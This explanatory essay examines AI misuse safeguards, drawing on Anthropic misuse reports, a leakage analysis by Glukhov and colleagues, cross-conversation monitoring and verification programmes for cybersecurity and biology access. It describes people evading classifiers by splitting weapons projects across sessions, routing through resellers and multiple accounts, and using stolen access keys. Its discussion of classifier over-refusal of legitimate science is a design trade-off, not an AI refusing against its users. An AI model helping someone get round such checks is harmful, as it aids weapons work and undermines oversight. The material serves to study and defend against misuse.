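Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to source goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for government and defence customers. The buyer asked for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each request looked mundane. A classifier aimed at weapons would miss such a project, and one broad enough to catch it would also block requests from ordinary purchasing departments.

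People can also divide a project deliberately. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and spread the work over several sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all.

Every target in the chemistry example, from the narrowest to the broadest, has the same weakness. Someone trying to make a nerve agent would probably also have ordinary questions about laboratory safety or shipping, which belong to general chemistry or to no science. Widening the target to all of chemistry would catch only some of those questions, and it would also catch questions from students and water-treatment engineers.

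### Measuring leakage as information

Most safety tests judge each answer separately as acceptable or unacceptable. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much an attacker learns about a harmful question from all the answers together.

Let $A_q$ be the set of answers to a harmful question $q$ that would be dangerous to know. The attacker starts with a degree of belief $p(a)$ in each possible answer $a$, and has a new belief $p(a \mid h)$ after a series of exchanges $h$ with the model. The information leaked, in bits, is

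$$\sum_{a \in A_q} p(a \mid h)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(a)}$$

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's belief in an answer has grown, and the factor in front gives more weight to answers the attacker ends up believing. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% therefore counts as 0.03 bits of leakage and a rise from 10% to 90% as 2.85 bits, even though the logarithm is the same for both. The sum leaves out wrong answers because a developer has no reason to stop an attacker from becoming confident in them.

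Suppose an attacker is choosing among three answers and gives the right one a 10% chance and each wrong one 45%. One harmless fact rules out the first wrong answer, and another rules out the second.

| What the attacker has learned | Belief in the right answer | Information leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 bits |
| Either fact alone | 18% | 0.16 bits |
| Both facts | 100% | 3.32 bits |

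The two facts together leak about 21 times as much as either one alone. A reviewer who saw each in a separate conversation could reasonably approve both.

Glukhov and colleagues compare this to a problem in data privacy. Organisations used to anonymise records by removing names and other identifiers, but researchers could still identify people from unusual combinations of the remaining details. Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which limits how much a data release can reveal about any one person.

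### What a limit on information costs

A similar limit for a language model would require that no exchange leaks more than $\varepsilon$ bits on average, whatever the attacker asks. Glukhov and colleagues show that a developer could achieve this by answering at random. The system gives the model's real answer with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{I_{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns an empty reply. $I_{\max}$ is the average leakage from the most revealing exchange possible. If that exchange leaks 2 bits and the limit is 0.5, the system answers a quarter of the time. Harmless users get a quarter of the usefulness too, because the system can't tell them apart from attackers.

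Attackers can ask several questions, so Glukhov and colleagues also give a limit for $k$ exchanges. This limit is $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for how much the replies depend on each other, which is zero if the right answer to the harmful question fully determines every reply. To keep the total over ten exchanges to 0.5 bits, the system would have to set $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 and answer only 2.5% of the time.

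The three-answer example shows that this theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose the two facts are the only useful replies, and the limit has to cover only an attacker with those starting beliefs. Averaged over the replies this attacker might receive, either fact alone leaks 0.086 bits, so the theorem limits the pair to 0.17 bits, but the pair leaks 0.33. The last step of the proof assumes that a sum can't be negative, which is true if the sum covers every possible answer but not always true if it covers only the dangerous ones.

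The rule holds for mutual information, a standard measure that also counts what the attacker learns about wrong answers. A developer could limit mutual information instead, but would then have to censor some replies that only make attackers more confident in their mistakes. The error strengthens the case against checking answers one at a time, because several small leaks can together reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone.

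Another result concerns a harmless user who wants to learn something from the model. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{information gained} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \min_{q}\,\big[\, H(\text{user's answer} \mid \text{harmful answer}) + I_{\text{permitted}} \,\big]$$

$H$ is how uncertain someone who already knew the harmful answer would still be about the answer to the user's question. $I_{\text{permitted}}$ is what an attacker learns from the reply about answers that are safe to believe. The minimum means the most restrictive harmful question sets the limit.

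Someone who knows how to make a nerve agent could still know nothing about photosynthesis, so $H$ is large for the student's question and the limit barely restricts the reply. If the harmful answer would also answer the pesticide chemist's question, $H$ is zero, and she can learn little more than $\varepsilon$ unless the reply also moves an attacker towards a safe conclusion. How much information she loses depends on how much her question overlaps with a harmful one, regardless of which topics the designer lists.

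No developer could apply these limits exactly, because doing so would require a list of every dangerous question with its answers and an estimate of what each attacker already believes. The results also give only an upper limit on what harmless users can learn, so they don't show how much those users would lose under a real safeguard. They do show that better detection can't remove the conflict when harmless and harmful questions depend on the same knowledge.

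### The same request from different people

Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that could have contributed to weapons. The users were working scientists, or people serving them, who had got around the company's ban on use in certain countries. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| A grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous | The classifier blocked the requests |
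| Several weeks of planning for similar work on another virus | Only Anthropic's weakest models helped, because classifiers protect the stronger ones |
| A grant application to study how a family of viruses disables immune defences | Claude Opus 5 wrote it in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules, with software to optimise them | The classifier mostly allowed it |
| The redesign of several toxins by computer | The classifier mostly allowed it |

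The classifiers were meant to keep novices from making known weapons, so by design they mostly allowed the venom and toxin projects. Both projects had largely medical aims, and research of this kind led to the drug captopril. But the venom collection also included molecules that cause paralysis, and the scientist redesigning toxins asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. That request might indicate a secret weapons programme or an ordinary wish to protect unpublished work.

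Outsiders cannot tell whether helping these projects was leakage or blocking them would have been over-refusal, and even the scientists may not know. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Asking users to state their purpose therefore has limited value, because an honest answer can be wrong.

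Anthropic concludes that in highly technical dual-use fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities. But the company chose its cases for being notable, and it runs such a programme itself. In a broader search, it found about 35 research efforts over 30 days linked to institutions of adversarial states. Although Anthropic had picked this group out as suspicious, most of the work appeared to be harmless civilian science.

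### Monitoring across conversations

A monitor that sees a user's whole history can look for combinations of requests that would be harmless on their own. How well this works depends on how rare the combination is among harmless users. Suppose a harmful project needs answers to five kinds of question, and 1% of harmless users ask each kind. If these were independent of each other, only one harmless user in 10 billion would ask all five.

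However, professional work often leads the same user to ask several of these questions. If users who ask one kind have a 50% chance of asking the next kind on the list, 625 harmless users in a million ask all five. With ten malicious users in the same million, fewer than 2% of the monitor's flags would be correct. A flag can still justify human review.

The monitor can also only combine requests it can link to one user. In the case of the immune-defence grant, a single account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Conversely, a freelance team in Russia building military drone software had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary work. A monitor that treats each account as one person could combine strangers' requests into a project that doesn't exist, or detect only part of a real one.

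Monitoring often takes effect only after the model has helped. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni group, its members had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that work without Claude. In the first biology case, the operator of the platform behind the request regained access within days of a ban. A classifier can stop an answer before anyone reads it, so monitoring supplements classifiers rather than replacing them.

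Developers can't review conversations they haven't kept. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing, and the platform in the first biology case used such an agreement to hide what its customers were asking. Keeping the data would help an investigator, but it would also expose the unpublished work of many harmless laboratories.

### A different breadth for each group

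Access can also depend on who is asking, as it does with Fable and Mythos. Overall leakage is then the average of the groups' leakage rates, weighted by their shares of malicious requests. Overall over-refusal is likewise the average of their over-refusal rates, weighted by their shares of harmless requests. Suppose a developer applies the broad block from the earlier example to the public and the narrow block to verified users, who send 30% of harmless biology requests.

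| Policy | Over-refusal within biology | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Broad block for everyone | 90% | 1% |
| Narrow block for everyone | 1% | 10% |
| Narrow block for verified users, who send 2% of malicious requests | 63% | 1.2% |
| Narrow block for verified users, who send 20% of malicious requests | 63% | 2.8% |

Verification greatly reduces over-refusal for users who obtain it, but over-refusal remains high for everyone else. Verification adds little leakage if attackers rarely get verified. If they often do, the wider access given to verified users becomes the main route for harmful requests.

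### Three tiers for cybersecurity

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides users into groups in this way. It had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three, each with weaker cybersecurity safeguards on certain Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
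| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main proof required | Identity or business documents, a description of the work | Evidence of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't permit |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

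Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Every tier also prohibits requests with a stated malicious intent, but this rule will miss users who don't state their intent. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about virology gets the same treatment as before.

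Incident response is among the work that Defense Access unlocks, although Anthropic had earlier classed it as benign work that its safeguards should allow. For these users, verification is partly a remedy for the safety margin and the classifier's mistakes, but Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

The proof required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company with its own testing team needs evidence of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs evidence of the team's skill, such as professional qualifications or a redacted report. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year and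 employ at least two qualified testers. It must also supply public information about its services and recent evidence of client work.

These approvals cover an organisation's own systems. To use the model on behalf of customers, a firm needs separate approval for each service or product. In the services Anthropic currently accepts, customers receive finished work or use a restricted product, and can't direct the model themselves. Otherwise, one verified firm could pass its wider access on to any number of unverified people.

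### Access for biologists

Biology programmes have been more selective. In September 2026, R&D World reported that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives invited US organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. According to The Decoder, the company originally planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards.

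Anthropic has also offered smaller exceptions to applicants for its rare disease research grants, who could be eligible if their projects were likely to trigger the biology classifiers. An exemption for one project can be narrower than approval for a whole institution, because the developer knows what the researchers intend to ask.

Organisations that want to use OpenAI's main models for biology research can apply through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which asks them to describe themselves and their intended uses. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life sciences model, to selected business customers in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide that September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

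OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions with existing service agreements a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI reviews their governance and their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### Who bears the cost

Checks like these favour large, established institutions. Even a skilled independent penetration tester can't apply for Red Team Access, and a newly founded firm may have none of the accepted proofs. Foreign laboratories couldn't use the September version of Anthropic's biology programme. OpenAI's wider geographical reach helps only organisations that meet its other conditions.

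The pesticide chemist could have trouble getting access even if she worked at a large company. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists the conditions for GPT-Rosalind at launch as work on improving human health, legitimate research, and strong security and governance. Her research is legitimate, but it may not meet the health condition because its purpose is to protect crops. The emergency doctor and the reporter could also have trouble, because they need an occasional answer rather than support for a research programme.

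Cost can also be a barrier, although developers can remove it more easily than the others. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that OpenAI pays for access for selected developers and government partners working on pandemic defences.

Applicants also give up some privacy. Individuals applying to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. The programme normally requires Anthropic to keep users' data, and people may review conversations that its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep it for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data on systems they control, which would preserve the record while reducing the loss of privacy.

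Delay matters most in emergencies. A two-day wait is much harder on a hospital under attack than on a researcher planning next month's work. Reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, so the delay mainly affects offensive testing.

Verification also makes an approved account more valuable to steal. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen AI access keys, the codes that let programs use a model, from companies they broke into, and had used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Defense Access currently requires keys to expire within seven days, which would have cut that period by two thirds unless the thieves also stole the replacements. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow such keys.

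Technical controls can't stop an approved employee from misusing access. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers and limits the number of users, which reduces the number of people it has to trust. On Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work. The vetted group can therefore include people who don't need access, just as a target category can cover more than the harm it is meant to prevent.
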